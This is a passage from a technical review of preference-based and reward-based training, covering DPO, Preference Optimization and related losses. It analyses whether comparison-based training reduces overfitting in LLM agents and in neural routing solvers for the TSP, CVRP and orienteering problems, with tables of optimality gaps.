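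Liu and colleagues suggest that training in an environment harms performance elsewhere less when the environment has long observations and requires long plans. Realism seems to matter less, since Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, did less harm than AlfWorld, which simulates housework. Four environments are too few to establish this, and the model also improved least on Sokoban, the least harmful of the four. To check whether the small gain explained the small loss, they trained longer on Sokoban until the gain there reached 68.4 points. The average loss elsewhere grew to 4.7 points, still smaller than the loss from training on AlfWorld but no smaller than the loss from WebShop.

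Their intervention is better evidence. In about half of the training attempts, they added irrelevant text to the observations, such as a remark that the wall is blue, without changing the task or the reward. Average success in the other environments rose by a relative 6% to 43% across all six combinations of starting model and training environment. After WebShop training with the extra text, the model scored 25.8% on AlfWorld, compared with 17.0% without the text and 21.9% before any reward training. Like the recoloured backgrounds in games, the text seems to discourage reliance on incidental features of the training environment.

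Reasoning before each action also made a large difference. After AlfWorld training, the model scored 30.5% on WebShop when it reasoned step by step and 1.0% when it didn't, although its success in AlfWorld was high either way. Liu and colleagues switched off reasoning in both training and testing, so some of the gap may reflect how hard WebShop is without reasoning.

Earlier SFT also affected how much reward training on one task reduced success on another. Training on Sokoban cut WebShop success from 34.4% to 15.0% in a model without the SFT stage, but only from 38.3% to 34.0% in the model with it. The SFT examples for WebShop were the model's own attempts, not selected for success. SFT did not prevent losses on Sokoban, which it had left out. WebShop training lowered Sokoban success from 14.1% to 9.0% in the model with SFT and left it almost unchanged in the model without SFT.

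### What the comparison with imitation leaves open

A reward-trained model can transfer better than one trained with SFT and still overfit. Liu and colleagues' models, for example, transferred better but did worse on unfamiliar tasks than they had before training. Comparing a model's scores on unfamiliar tasks with its scores before training shows whether training damaged it, and comparing them with its score in the training environment shows how much of the improvement carries over. By the second comparison, Xi and colleagues' agents overfit heavily to their training environments, even where their scores elsewhere went up.

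The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the reward, because reward training and SFT differ in who writes the answers, how many there are, whether training uses wrong ones, and how much it changes the model. Hou and colleagues' experiment suggests that the answers account for much of the difference, because a model that imitated them, without any reward in its own updates, did as well outside mathematics. Most of these experiments used open models from 2024 and 2025 with at most 20 billion parameters. Ren and colleagues found that a model's strength affects whether imitation generalizes, so the comparison could come out differently for the much stronger models of late 2026.

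The agent experiments provide evidence about the effect of reward size. In AlfWorld and WebShop, Liu and colleagues gave a reward of 10 for success, 0 for failure and a small penalty for invalid actions. As in CoinRun, comparisons between attempts would have carried almost the same information, so they would have been very unlikely to prevent the performance losses that training in either environment caused in other environments. Xi and colleagues used success-or-failure rewards in three environments and finer-grained rewards in WebShop and BabyAI. The finer-grained rewards were associated with less transfer in the larger model and slightly more in the smaller one.

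## How training on comparisons works

A program can check arithmetic, but no program can reliably score a summary. People also struggle to score summaries, but they find it easier to pick the better of two, so developers of language models collect these choices and train on them. Pan and colleagues apply the mathematics of that training to routes, even though a program can score a route exactly.

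### Turning choices into scores

Most of these methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each output $y$ for a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and the gap between two scores determines how often a judge picks one output over the other:

$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

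The left-hand side is the probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$. With equal scores, each output wins half the time. A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding 10 to both scores does not change the probability.

The model estimates the difference between two outputs' scores from how often judges prefer one to the other. If judges choose the first output 73 times out of 100, its score is about 1 higher than the second's. If they choose it every time, the data put no upper limit on the difference, because a larger one always fits slightly better.

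Human choices can violate the model's assumptions. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when different qualities decide different comparisons. Judges can also disagree with each other, and it's impossible to tell from pairwise choices alone how many kinds of judge there are. Comparisons of tour length have neither problem, since every program that measures two tours will find the same one shorter, and lengths can't form such a cycle.

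### Two ways to train a policy

The older method fits a reward model first. This is a network, usually a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, and its training minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the output that the judge preferred, $y_l$ is the other one and $\phi$ is the reward model's weights. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to maximise $r_\phi$, with a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) calls this the standard approach. When the judges are people, its name is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

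RLHF uses the comparisons only to train the reward model. The policy is still trained to maximize reward, so it can overfit in all the usual ways and also exploit the reward model's errors.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to leave out the reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the same objective, reward minus a drift penalty of strength $\beta$. If the policy could take any form, the best one would be

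$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. What remains depends only on the policy and the reference model. Let $u_\theta(y)$ be the reward that the policy implies for an answer, without the term that cancels:

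$$u_\theta(y)=\beta\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

DPO then minimises the reward model's loss with $u_\theta$ in place of $r_\phi$:

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(u_\theta(y_w)-u_\theta(y_l)\big)\big]$$

Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely. The update is larger when the policy favours the rejected answer more than the reference model does. Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without this weighting and found that it could make the language model degenerate. DPO can train on a fixed collection of judged pairs, so the model doesn't need to write new answers during training.

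### Deriving Preference Optimization

PO follows the same steps without a reference model. Pan and colleagues begin with an objective that rewards short tours and also rewards the policy for keeping its options open:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_\tau\pi(\tau\mid x)\,r(x,\tau)+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi)\Big],\qquad \mathcal{H}(\pi)=-\sum_\tau\pi(\tau\mid x)\log\pi(\tau\mid x)$$

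The second term, $\mathcal{H}$, is the entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. It is 0 if one tour has all the probability, and $\log 4\approx1.39$ if four tours share it equally. $\alpha$ sets the weight given to entropy. Computing $\mathcal{H}$ directly would mean summing over all $4.7\times10^{155}$ tours.

To find the best policy for one map, define

$$\pi^*(\tau\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,\tau)/\alpha}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_\tau e^{r(x,\tau)/\alpha}$$

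Taking logarithms gives $r=\alpha\log\pi^*+\alpha\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective for that map turns it into

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[r(x,\tau)-\alpha\log\pi(\tau\mid x)\big]=\alpha\log Z(x)-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(\tau\mid x)}{\pi^*(\tau\mid x)}\right]$$

The expectation on the right is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two policies. It is never negative and is zero only when they are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. With $\alpha=0.05$, for example, $\pi^*$ makes a tour of length 7.80 about 2.7 times as likely as one of length 7.85.

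Subtracting the rewards of two tours of the same map removes $Z(x)$:

$$r(x,\tau_1)-r(x,\tau_2)=\alpha\big[\log\pi^*(\tau_1\mid x)-\log\pi^*(\tau_2\mid x)\big]$$

PO puts the trained policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$ and inserts the result into the Bradley-Terry model. The probability that $\tau_1$ beats $\tau_2$ becomes $\sigma(\alpha[\log\pi_\theta(\tau_1\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(\tau_2\mid x)])$, and training maximises its logarithm over all pairs in which $\tau_1$ is the better tour. For a set $S$ of sampled tours, the gradient is

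$$\frac{\alpha}{|S|^2}\sum_{\tau\in S}\left[\sum_{\tau'\text{ longer than }\tau}\sigma\big(\hat r(\tau')-\hat r(\tau)\big)-\sum_{\tau'\text{ shorter than }\tau}\sigma\big(\hat r(\tau)-\hat r(\tau')\big)\right]\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau\mid x)$$

with $\hat r(\tau)=\alpha\log\pi_\theta(\tau\mid x)$. The bracket does the job of the advantage in REINFORCE. A tour gains probability for each sibling it beats and loses some for each sibling that beats it.

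#### Where the labels come from

PO gets its labels by measuring the tours, so it needs the reward function but no human judges. In the published code, the loss function takes the rewards as input and uses them only to compare each tour with every other, which makes 4,950 pairs for 100 tours. If two tours tie, neither counts as better and the pair has no effect. A policy that builds the same loop from every starting city therefore learns nothing from that map, just as it would with a group-mean baseline.

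Exact labels also mean that minimising PO's loss doesn't solve the entropy-regularised objective that inspired it. The formula for $\pi^*$ makes a tour of length 7.80 about 1.5 times as likely as one of length 7.82. But the shorter tour wins every comparison, as with the unanimous judges, so the loss keeps falling as the ratio grows past 1.5. Pan and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that a near-certain preference requires an unlimited difference in the policy's implied rewards. They chose $\alpha$ by trying seven values between 0.005 and 2.

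After ordinary training, PO can add a fine-tuning stage with local search, a procedure that makes small changes to a tour and keeps the ones that shorten it. The program improves each sampled tour and trains the policy to prefer the improved version. REINFORCE would need a correction to do this, because its formula assumes that the policy produced the tours. On the TSP, fine-tuning took 100 epochs, after 2,000 epochs of ordinary training. Local search brings in information from outside the policy, so a gain from this stage doesn't come from comparisons alone.

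### Four tours of one map

Suppose the policy samples four tours, all equally likely. Every $\sigma$ in the gradient is then 0.5. The shortest tour is preferred to the other three, so PO gives it a weight of $3\times0.5/4=0.375$, before multiplying by $\alpha$.

| Tour length | REINFORCE, group-mean baseline | Same, after multiplying lengths by ten | Divided by standard deviation (GRPO) | PO, before $\alpha$ |
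|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.80 | +0.05 | +0.5 | +1.01 | +0.375 |
| 7.82 | +0.03 | +0.3 | +0.61 | +0.125 |
| 7.85 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.125 |
| 7.93 | −0.08 | −0.8 | −1.62 | −0.375 |

Multiplying all the lengths by ten changes the weights in REINFORCE but not in preference optimisation (PO). Pan and colleagues present this insensitivity to scale as an advantage of comparisons, but dividing rewards by their standard deviation also removes the effect of scale. Pointerformer, one of the solvers they retrained, already normalised its rewards, and PO still improved its tours, so something besides scale must have helped.

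POMO trains with Adam, an optimizer that divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so multiplying every reward in training by ten would make little difference. Adam should also partly compensate for the learning signal shrinking as tours become more alike. But it can't correct for differences in reward size between maps in the same batch.

PO differs more clearly from GRPO when one tour is very bad. If the last tour has length 9.00 instead of 7.93, the GRPO weights become +0.62, +0.58, +0.52 and −1.73. The three good tours now get almost equal weights, and the policy learns mainly to avoid the bad one. PO's weights don't change, so it still separates the 7.80 tour from the 7.85 tour. The drawback is that PO would also use the same weights for tours of length 7.800, 7.801, 7.802 and 7.803, where the order hardly matters.

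With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the two approaches are nearly the same. Suppose one of eight equally likely answers is correct. The group-mean baseline gives the correct answer a weight of +0.875 and each wrong answer −0.125. PO gives them +0.4375 and −0.0625, half as much. Comparisons can make a real difference only when the reward distinguishes more than two levels of quality, as tour length does.

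Weighting each pair by its gap in length makes PO equivalent to REINFORCE, at least while the tours are equally likely. The shortest tour is shorter than the other three by 0.02, 0.05 and 0.13. These gaps add up to 0.20, and a quarter of that is 0.05, the tour's advantage in REINFORCE. The same calculation gives +0.03, 0 and −0.08 for the others. PO therefore drops REINFORCE's weighting by the gap and adds an adjustment for how likely each tour already is under the policy.

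### Why comparisons might improve transfer

PO gives maps equal influence even when their rewards have different scales. If tours on a clustered map are half as long as those on a uniform map but differ from one another by the same percentages, the group-mean baseline gives the clustered map half the weight. Equal weighting could help a solver that trains on many sizes and layouts, such as the one Zhou and colleagues trained on 341 tasks. It helps much less for a solver trained only on uniform maps with 100 cities, because their rewards all have a similar scale. GRPO would provide the same benefit as PO in either case.

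PO may also help by increasing exploration. Pan and colleagues measured the entropy of their solvers early in training, summed over all the steps of a tour, and found it much higher with PO than with REINFORCE. More varied tours could give the policy practice at recovering from mistakes, much as broader exploration helped Jiang and colleagues' game-playing agents on new levels. But PO's more varied tours are still all on uniform maps, and the loss doesn't ensure that entropy stays high later in training, because it keeps falling as the gap in probability between the better and worse tours widens.

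PO also makes smaller updates once the policy ranks a pair correctly, which could keep the policy from fitting its training maps too closely. Pan and colleagues suggest something similar when they describe the Bradley-Terry model as a conservative choice that can reduce overfitting on smaller problems. But the effect is weak at their TSP setting of $\alpha=0.05$. A pair's weight is 0.50 when the two tours are equally likely under the policy, and it falls only to 0.41 when the better tour is a thousand times as likely as the worse one.

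The PO experiments with POMO on the CVRP used an exponential function in place of $\sigma$. The logarithm of $e^{\alpha z}$ is $\alpha z$, whose slope is constant, so every pair keeps its full weight however well the policy ranks it. The four tours would get weights of +0.75, +0.25, −0.25 and −0.75 throughout training. PO is then REINFORCE with the reward changed to the share of sibling tours that a tour beats minus the share that beat it. If PO transfers better on the CVRP, smaller updates for correctly ranked pairs can't be the reason.

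They chose the exponential function because they consider these shrinking updates a weakness on harder problems, where the policy could settle on mediocre tours. The shrinking updates might therefore limit overfitting but also stop learning too early.

### Ranks in place of learned scores

The argument for discarding the size of rewards is stronger when a reward model supplies them. Such a model learns from choices, so it may know which of two summaries is better without giving a meaningful measure of how much better. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, therefore keep GRPO's training procedure but replace its advantages with evenly spaced ranks. For a group of $G$ answers, the answer in place $k$ gets

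$$\hat A=2-(k-1)\frac{4}{G-1}$$

A group of four answers gets +2, +0.67, −0.67 and −2. These values are proportional to PO's weights for the four equally likely tours, although GOPO never compares the answers' probabilities.

Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to summarise posts, chat and follow instructions. At each step, the model wrote eight answers to each of 128 prompts, and a separate reward model scored them. The researchers asked GPT-5 to compare answers from models trained with GOPO and GRPO for the same number of steps. The 8-billion-parameter GOPO model won 52–61% of the comparisons on summaries and 46–59% on chat, depending on the training step and how randomly the models sampled their answers. GOPO also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps.

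Part of the faster progress may come from larger updates. With eight answers per prompt, the typical size (root mean square) of GOPO's advantages is 31% larger than that of GRPO's, which also makes the drift penalty relatively weaker. Choi and colleagues report that GOPO moves away from the reference model faster. A GRPO run with advantages scaled up by the same amount would show how much of the gain comes from ranking. The test summaries and chats came from the same data sets as the training prompts, so these win rates aren't evidence of better transfer.

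GOPO addresses the problem that a reward model can exaggerate the gap between two answers. Tour lengths don't have this problem because they are measured exactly, so the gap between tours of length 7.80 and 7.93 really is 0.13. Discarding the size of that gap may make training more stable, but it doesn't correct any measurement error.

### What the order leaves out

Ordinal feedback ranks answers, and cardinal feedback also gives the size of the differences between them. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that language models need cardinal feedback. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and another improves the style of its answers to two other prompts. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, but the first is far better if the medical correction is worth 100 and each style improvement is worth 0.2.

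No method that uses only ordinal comparisons can always select the best available model. The proof constructs two sets of values that would produce the same comparisons but make different models best. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because they don't record how much better one answer is than another. The problem arises only when choosing a model involves a trade-off between prompts. If one model gave the best answer to every prompt, comparisons alone would identify it.

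Whitfill and Slocum give two reasons to doubt that the Bradley-Terry model can use how often people choose each answer to estimate how much better one is than the other. First, nearly everyone would prefer correct spelling to an obvious mistake and safe medical advice to dangerous advice, so the model would treat the two improvements as equally important. Second, real data sets usually contain only one judgement of each pair, which doesn't show how often people would choose each answer.

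In one study, researchers asked people how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, instead of just which answer was better, and collected more than 25,000 such judgements. The labellers reported that this took about 6% to 10% longer than picking a winner. The researchers then used a cardinal version of DPO, which trains the model so that the gap between its implied rewards for the two answers matches the stated amount. On held-out pairs, its squared error in predicting those amounts was 56% lower than that of ordinary DPO. This comparison favours the cardinal method, since only that method trained on the amounts, but models trained with it also scored higher on Arena-Hard, a separate benchmark of open-ended prompts.

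For routes, the stated amount would be the difference in length, which takes no effort to collect. Fitting $\alpha[\log\pi_\theta(\tau_1\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(\tau_2\mid x)]$ to that difference for every pair would recover $\pi^*$, the solution that PO's derivation starts from but that training on its win-or-lose labels can't reach.

A routing solver also faces trade-offs between maps if its network is too small to handle them all well. Suppose one change to its weights shortens the tour of one map by 5%, while another shortens the tours of two maps by 0.1% each. Training on average length favours the first change, while training on the number of wins favours the second. Large errors are most likely on clustered maps, so this difference could affect transfer.

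Training on comparisons can also favour risky choices. Suppose a policy chooses equally often between two ways of starting a tour. The safe start always leads to a length of 7.85. The risky start leads to 7.80 in 60% of attempts and 9.00 in the rest, an average of 8.28. REINFORCE shifts probability towards the safe start because its average is lower, whereas PO shifts it towards the risky start because that gives the shorter tour in 60% of comparisons between them. This may do no harm on a familiar map, because POMO builds 800 tours and keeps the shortest, but on an unfamiliar map the 7.80 outcome might become too rare to rely on.

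#### Putting the sizes back

Several later methods for routing restore some information about how much tours differ in length. *BOPO* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), developed at the same time as PO, compares only the best tour with a selection of the others and multiplies the difference in average log-probability per step by the ratio of the two lengths. This ratio matters early in training, when a poor tour might be 50% longer than the best one. It has almost no effect once the policy is good, because the tours then have similar lengths, such as 7.80 and 7.93, which give a ratio of only 1.02.

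*APO2CS* (Yang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) divides each difference in length by the largest difference in the group and gives pairs with larger differences up to twice the weight. This change to the loss, along with a related change inside $\sigma$, cut the optimality gap on the TSP from 0.51% to 0.33% with 50 cities and from 0.59% to 0.36% with 100. But the version that ignores the sizes of the differences seems to have been a weak baseline. Its gap of 0.59% is worse than the 0.43% the same paper reports for ordinary POMO, and much worse than the 0.17% it reports for PO.

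Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoPref*, used a language model to propose new loss functions and tested them in short training runs. They argue that PO's equal weights let near-ties drown out more informative pairs. The objective they found for the TSP gives more weight to a pair when the gap in length is large relative to the typical spread on that map, and when the policy's probabilities for the two tours are far apart. Like GRPO, it therefore measures differences in length relative to each map. The search rejected any candidate whose loss changed when all the lengths were rescaled.

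Gu and colleagues also tested the parts of their objective separately on 100-city maps like those seen in training. Adding only the new weights to PO's loss, to restore the sizes, shortened the average tour by just 0.0011, or about 0.01%. Changing only the loss for each pair, with equal weights, shortened it by 0.0039, and making both changes shortened it by 0.0067.

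## Comparison-trained routing solvers on unseen distributions

The claim that PO reduces overfitting rests mainly on one experiment. Pan and colleagues trained POMO on uniform maps, once with REINFORCE and once with PO. They then tested both solvers, without further training, on 10,000 instances of each of five other layouts.

The table gives average optimality gaps, measured against LKH for the TSP and HGS for the CVRP. The first row comes from Pan and colleagues' main experiments on uniform problems with 100 stops. The reduction is the share of the REINFORCE gap that PO removed.

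| Layout | TSP, REINFORCE | TSP, PO | Reduction | CVRP, REINFORCE | CVRP, PO | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (training) | 0.15% | 0.07% | 53% | 1.76% | 1.37% | 22% |
| Clusters | 2.09% | 1.12% | 46% | 2.28% | 1.73% | 24% |
| Expansion | 0.60% | 0.34% | 43% | 1.29% | 1.12% | 13% |
| Explosion | 0.20% | 0.06% | 70% | 0.97% | 0.76% | 22% |
| Grid | 0.16% | 0.04% | 75% | 0.86% | 0.63% | 27% |
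| Implosion | 0.15% | 0.05% | 67% | 0.87% | 0.65% | 25% |

PO has the smaller gap in all ten tests on unfamiliar layouts, and Pan and colleagues conclude that it reduces overfitting. But PO also has the smaller gap on uniform maps, so it may produce a solver that is better on every kind of map rather than one that overfits less.

### Less overfitting or a better solver?

On the TSP, PO's largest reductions are on explosion, grid and implosion maps. The REINFORCE solver had almost no overfitting to reduce there, since its gaps of 0.15% to 0.20% are close to its 0.15% on uniform maps. These layouts are also fairly similar to the training maps. The best tours average 7.79 on grids and 7.61 on implosion maps, close to the 7.76 on uniform maps of 100 cities, while those on clustered maps average 3.66.

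The REINFORCE solver clearly lost performance on only two layouts, clusters and expansion. Its gap was 14 times as large on cluster maps as on uniform maps, and four times as large on expansion maps. PO reduced those gaps by 46% and 43%, slightly less than its 53% reduction on uniform maps. If PO specifically counteracted overfitting, its reductions should be largest on clusters and expansion.

The answer also depends on how we measure overfitting. Moving from uniform to clustered maps adds 1.94 percentage points to the REINFORCE solver's gap and 1.05 to the PO solver's, so PO overfits less if we measure the increase in points. But PO's gap grows by a factor of 16, compared with 14 for REINFORCE, so PO overfits slightly more if we measure the ratio. The ratio is more useful for telling the two explanations apart. If a training method halved a solver's gap on every kind of map, the solver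 would be just as specialised as before, and the ratio would stay the same even though the increase in points would halve.

The small differences between reductions mean little by themselves. Because of rounding, the reduction on uniform maps could be anywhere from 48% to 58%. The reduction also varies a lot between networks. On uniform TSP maps with 100 cities, PO cut the gap by 16% for the original Attention Model, 28% for Sym-NCO (a version of POMO that makes more use of a map's symmetries) and 60% for Pointerformer.

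PO's advantage on the TSP carried over almost in full from uniform to clustered maps. This counts against the worry that PO improves on uniform maps by exploiting their regularities more fully, because its advantage should then have shrunk or vanished on clustered maps.

### Doubts about the comparison

On CVRP, the REINFORCE solver's gap is 1.76% on the uniform problems it trained on but, surprisingly, below 1.3% on four of the five unfamiliar layouts. Easier problems don't seem to explain this, at least for implosion. HGS's routes there average 15.47, close to the length of good routes on uniform problems (about 15.6), yet the solver's gap is only half as large as on uniform problems. Pan and colleagues may have used different test settings or different trained copies of the solver in the two experiments. If so, the 22% reduction on uniform problems is a poor basis for judging the other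 reductions.

Augmentation, POMO's practice of solving each map in eight versions, could matter. Yang and colleagues compared POMO and PO on uniform problems with and without it.

| 100 stops, uniform | POMO (REINFORCE) | PO |
|---|---|---|
| TSP, no augmentation | 0.43% | 0.17% |
| TSP, augmentation | 0.13% | 0.15% |
| CVRP, no augmentation | 0.92% | 0.68% |
| CVRP, augmentation | 0.28% | 0.28% |

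PO has a clear advantage when each map gets one set of tours, but loses it with augmentation, which solves eight copies of the map and keeps the best tour. REINFORCE may catch up because its results vary more between copies, so it gains more from keeping the best. Pan and colleagues don't say whether they used augmentation in the zero-shot test. The small TSP gaps suggest that they did, because POMO without augmentation has a gap of more than 0.4% even on uniform maps.

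They also don't say whether the PO solver in this test had received the optional fine-tuning with local search, though the label in their table suggests it had not. Fine-tuning lowered PO's gap on uniform problems to 0.03% on the TSP and 1.19% on the CVRP, which are 80% and 32% lower than REINFORCE's gaps. If they tested the fine-tuned solver, every reduction on an unfamiliar layout was smaller than the one on uniform problems.

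The percentages also depend on the reference solutions, which come from HGS, a heuristic. Any excess length in HGS's routes lowers both solvers' measured gaps by the same amount. If its routes on grids were 0.3% too long, the true gaps would be about 1.16% and 0.93%, and PO's reduction would be 20% instead of 27%. The CVRP figures for grids are also inconsistent. The average lengths are 15.59 for HGS, 15.79 for REINFORCE and 15.76 for PO, which imply gaps of about 1.3% and 1.1%, but the gaps listed in the same table are 0.86% and 0.63%.

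PO may also have had more tuning, because Pan and colleagues tuned $\alpha$ for each combination of problem and network, while the solvers' other settings mostly followed the original publications. They also report no repeated training runs. Averaging over 10,000 maps measures one trained network precisely, but it doesn't show how much results on clusters vary between random seeds. D'Amour and colleagues found this kind of variation in other kinds of model.

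### Library problems

Pan and colleagues also retrained ELG, the solver with an added local policy, and tested it on the two public libraries.

| Test problems | ELG, REINFORCE | ELG, PO |
|---|---|---|
| TSPLIB, up to 200 cities | 1.12% | 1.04% |
| TSPLIB, 200 to 1,002 cities | 5.90% | 5.84% |
| CVRPLIB Set X, up to 200 customers | 4.51% | 4.39% |
| CVRPLIB Set X, 200 to 1,000 customers | 6.46% | 6.37% |

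PO is better in every row, but by at most 0.12 percentage points. Across TSPLIB, PO lowered the average gap from 3.08% to 3.00%, whereas replacing POMO with ELG had more than halved it. The solver's design therefore mattered far more than the choice between rewards and comparisons. Some of these groups contain only a few dozen problems and no runs were repeated, so differences this small could be due to chance.

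The related method BOPO produced larger improvements. Liao and colleagues used it to train POMO's network for 700 epochs and compared the result with the usual POMO, which had trained for 2,000. They also trained the same network with SLIM, which samples many tours, imitates the best one and discards the rest. All the figures below use augmentation. The TSPLIB groups are ordered from the smallest problems to the largest.

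| Test problems | POMO (REINFORCE) | SLIM | BOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 100 cities | 0.14% | 1.17% | 0.04% |
| TSPLIB, smallest group | 2.36% | 1.36% | 1.26% |
| TSPLIB, second group | 3.08% | 5.24% | 2.55% |
| TSPLIB, 200 to 499 cities | 14.81% | 16.99% | 10.41% |
| TSPLIB, largest group | 30.14% | 55.57% | 22.44% |

BOPO removed 71% of POMO's gap on uniform maps but only 17% to 47% on the library maps. We would again expect this from a better solver that still specialises in its training maps. However, the comparison is sensitive to augmentation, since without it BOPO removed only 20% of the gap on uniform maps, reducing it from 0.46% to 0.37%. The absolute figures are also hard to reproduce. Yang and colleagues report a gap of 0.22% for BOPO with augmentation, while Liao and colleagues report 0.04%.

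SLIM helps test whether numerical rewards cause overfitting, because it uses tour lengths only to find the best tour. It did worse than REINFORCE in three of the four library groups. Much of this must come from weaker training in general, since SLIM's gap on uniform maps was eight times POMO's. But SLIM beat POMO in the smallest library group, so the solver that does better on uniform maps doesn't always do better elsewhere.

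Methods that learn from comparisons can differ in how well they transfer. Liao and colleagues used four comparison-based losses to train one network for job-shop scheduling, which means ordering the steps of many jobs on shared machines so that the last job finishes as early as possible. On the standard LA benchmark, all four had an average gap of 2.9%. On the DMU benchmark, whose problems differ more from the training problems, the gaps ranged from 13.8% for BOPO to 15.2% for SimPO, which requires the preferred output to lead by a fixed margin. Liao and colleagues suspect that this margin causes overfitting.

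Gu and colleagues report that their automatically discovered losses beat the best hand-designed ones on problem sizes not used in the search. They trained new solvers at each of those sizes, so the result concerns how widely the losses are useful and does not show how a trained solver performs on unfamiliar problems.

### Where plain PO transfers worse

The strongest evidence against the idea that training on preference comparisons generally reduces overfitting comes from Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems*. They study problems in which the solver must choose what to include in its solution. In the orienteering problem, for example, each stop carries a prize, and the solver tries to collect the largest total prize within a travel distance limit.

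They trained POMO-style solvers on problems with 100 stops, using REINFORCE, PO and a reward-weighted version of PO. They tested them on larger generated problems and on OPLib, a public library that includes heavily clustered and irregular maps. The gap here is the shortfall in prizes relative to a reference solution, so a negative gap means the solver collected more than the reference.

| Test problems | REINFORCE | PO | Reward-weighted PO |
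|---|---|---|---|
| 100 stops (training size) | −0.05% | −0.38% | −0.46% |
| 500 stops | 19.77% | 56.04% | 7.70% |
| 1,000 stops | 31.43% | 64.36% | 13.93% |
| 2,000 stops | 40.39% | 70.60% | 19.28% |
| OPLib, 51 to 200 stops | 6.03% | 13.31% | 6.35% |
| OPLib, 201 to 400 stops | 10.98% | 41.47% | 10.77% |
| OPLib, 401 to 2,000 stops | 41.04% | 62.79% | 26.71% |
| OPLib, over 2,000 stops | 61.54% | 75.99% | 35.72% |

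(For the last entry, the paper's text gives 36.24%.)

PO does better than REINFORCE on the training distribution but worse everywhere else, often by a wide margin. The smallest library problems best show the effect of layout because their sizes are close to the training size, and PO's gap on them is more than twice REINFORCE's. On this routing problem, replacing rewards with comparisons made overfitting worse.

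Zhang and colleagues blame the loss of information about reward size. Two tours of the same map may differ in length by 1%, but two selections of stops can differ enormously in the prizes they collect. Their training curves also suggest a problem with PO's consistency. On 100 stops, its best attempt per map was about as good as the reward-weighted version's, but the average over all its attempts fluctuated throughout training. This fits the earlier concern that comparisons can favour risky choices, although the curves don't show that risk-taking causes the failures.

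#### Restoring the size of the reward

The reward-weighted method changes PO's loss in two ways. For a pair of solutions in which $\tau_1$ is better, let $m=\log\pi_\theta(\tau_1\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(\tau_2\mid x)$, and let $d$ be the difference in their rewards divided by the average difference in the batch. PO minimises $-\log\sigma(\alpha m)$. The new loss is

$$-(1+\lambda d)\log\sigma(\alpha m)-\log\sigma(-\alpha m)$$

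where $\lambda$ sets how much the size of the difference matters. The first term gives pairs with large differences more weight. The second pulls the two probabilities back together, so the loss has a minimum at a finite value:

$$m^*=\frac{1}{\alpha}\log(1+\lambda d)$$

Zhang and colleagues use $\alpha=0.05$ and $\lambda=0.5$ for orienteering. For a pair of solutions with an average difference, the loss is lowest when the better solution is about 3,300 times as likely as the other. For a pair with a tenth of that difference, the loss is lowest when the better solution is 2.7 times as likely. PO's loss has no such minimum. The two ratios leave out the method's correction for the number of stops in a solution.

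Both changes seem to help. In short training runs on 100 stops, solvers with only the extra weight collected an average of 32.23, and those with both changes collected 32.64. Some of the improvement over PO therefore comes from no longer forcing apart solutions that are almost equally good, rather than all of it coming from restoring the size of the reward.

#### Vehicle routing at larger sizes

For vehicle routing, where the solver has to serve every customer, the pattern is less one-sided. All these solvers trained on 100 customers.

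| Customers | POMO (REINFORCE) | PO | Reward-weighted PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.66% | 0.94% | 0.90% |
| 500 | 19.90% | 17.53% | 14.10% |
| 1,000 | 23.18% | 45.78% | 38.35% |
| 2,000 | 53.87% | 108.09% | 93.26% |

PO's gap is slightly smaller than POMO's with 500 customers but about twice as large with 1,000 and 2,000. The POMO column comes from a published network with its own training schedule, so these differences may come from the schedule rather than the loss. The two PO columns are easier to compare because Zhang and colleagues trained both. Reward weighting reduced PO's gap at every size, though by a much smaller share than in orienteering.

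Training on problems of the same size as the test problems had a much larger effect than the choice of loss. After further training on problems with 500 customers, the reward-weighted solver's gap at that size fell from 14.10% to 2.45%. Training on problems with 2,000 customers reduced its gap at that size from 93.26% to 7.21%.

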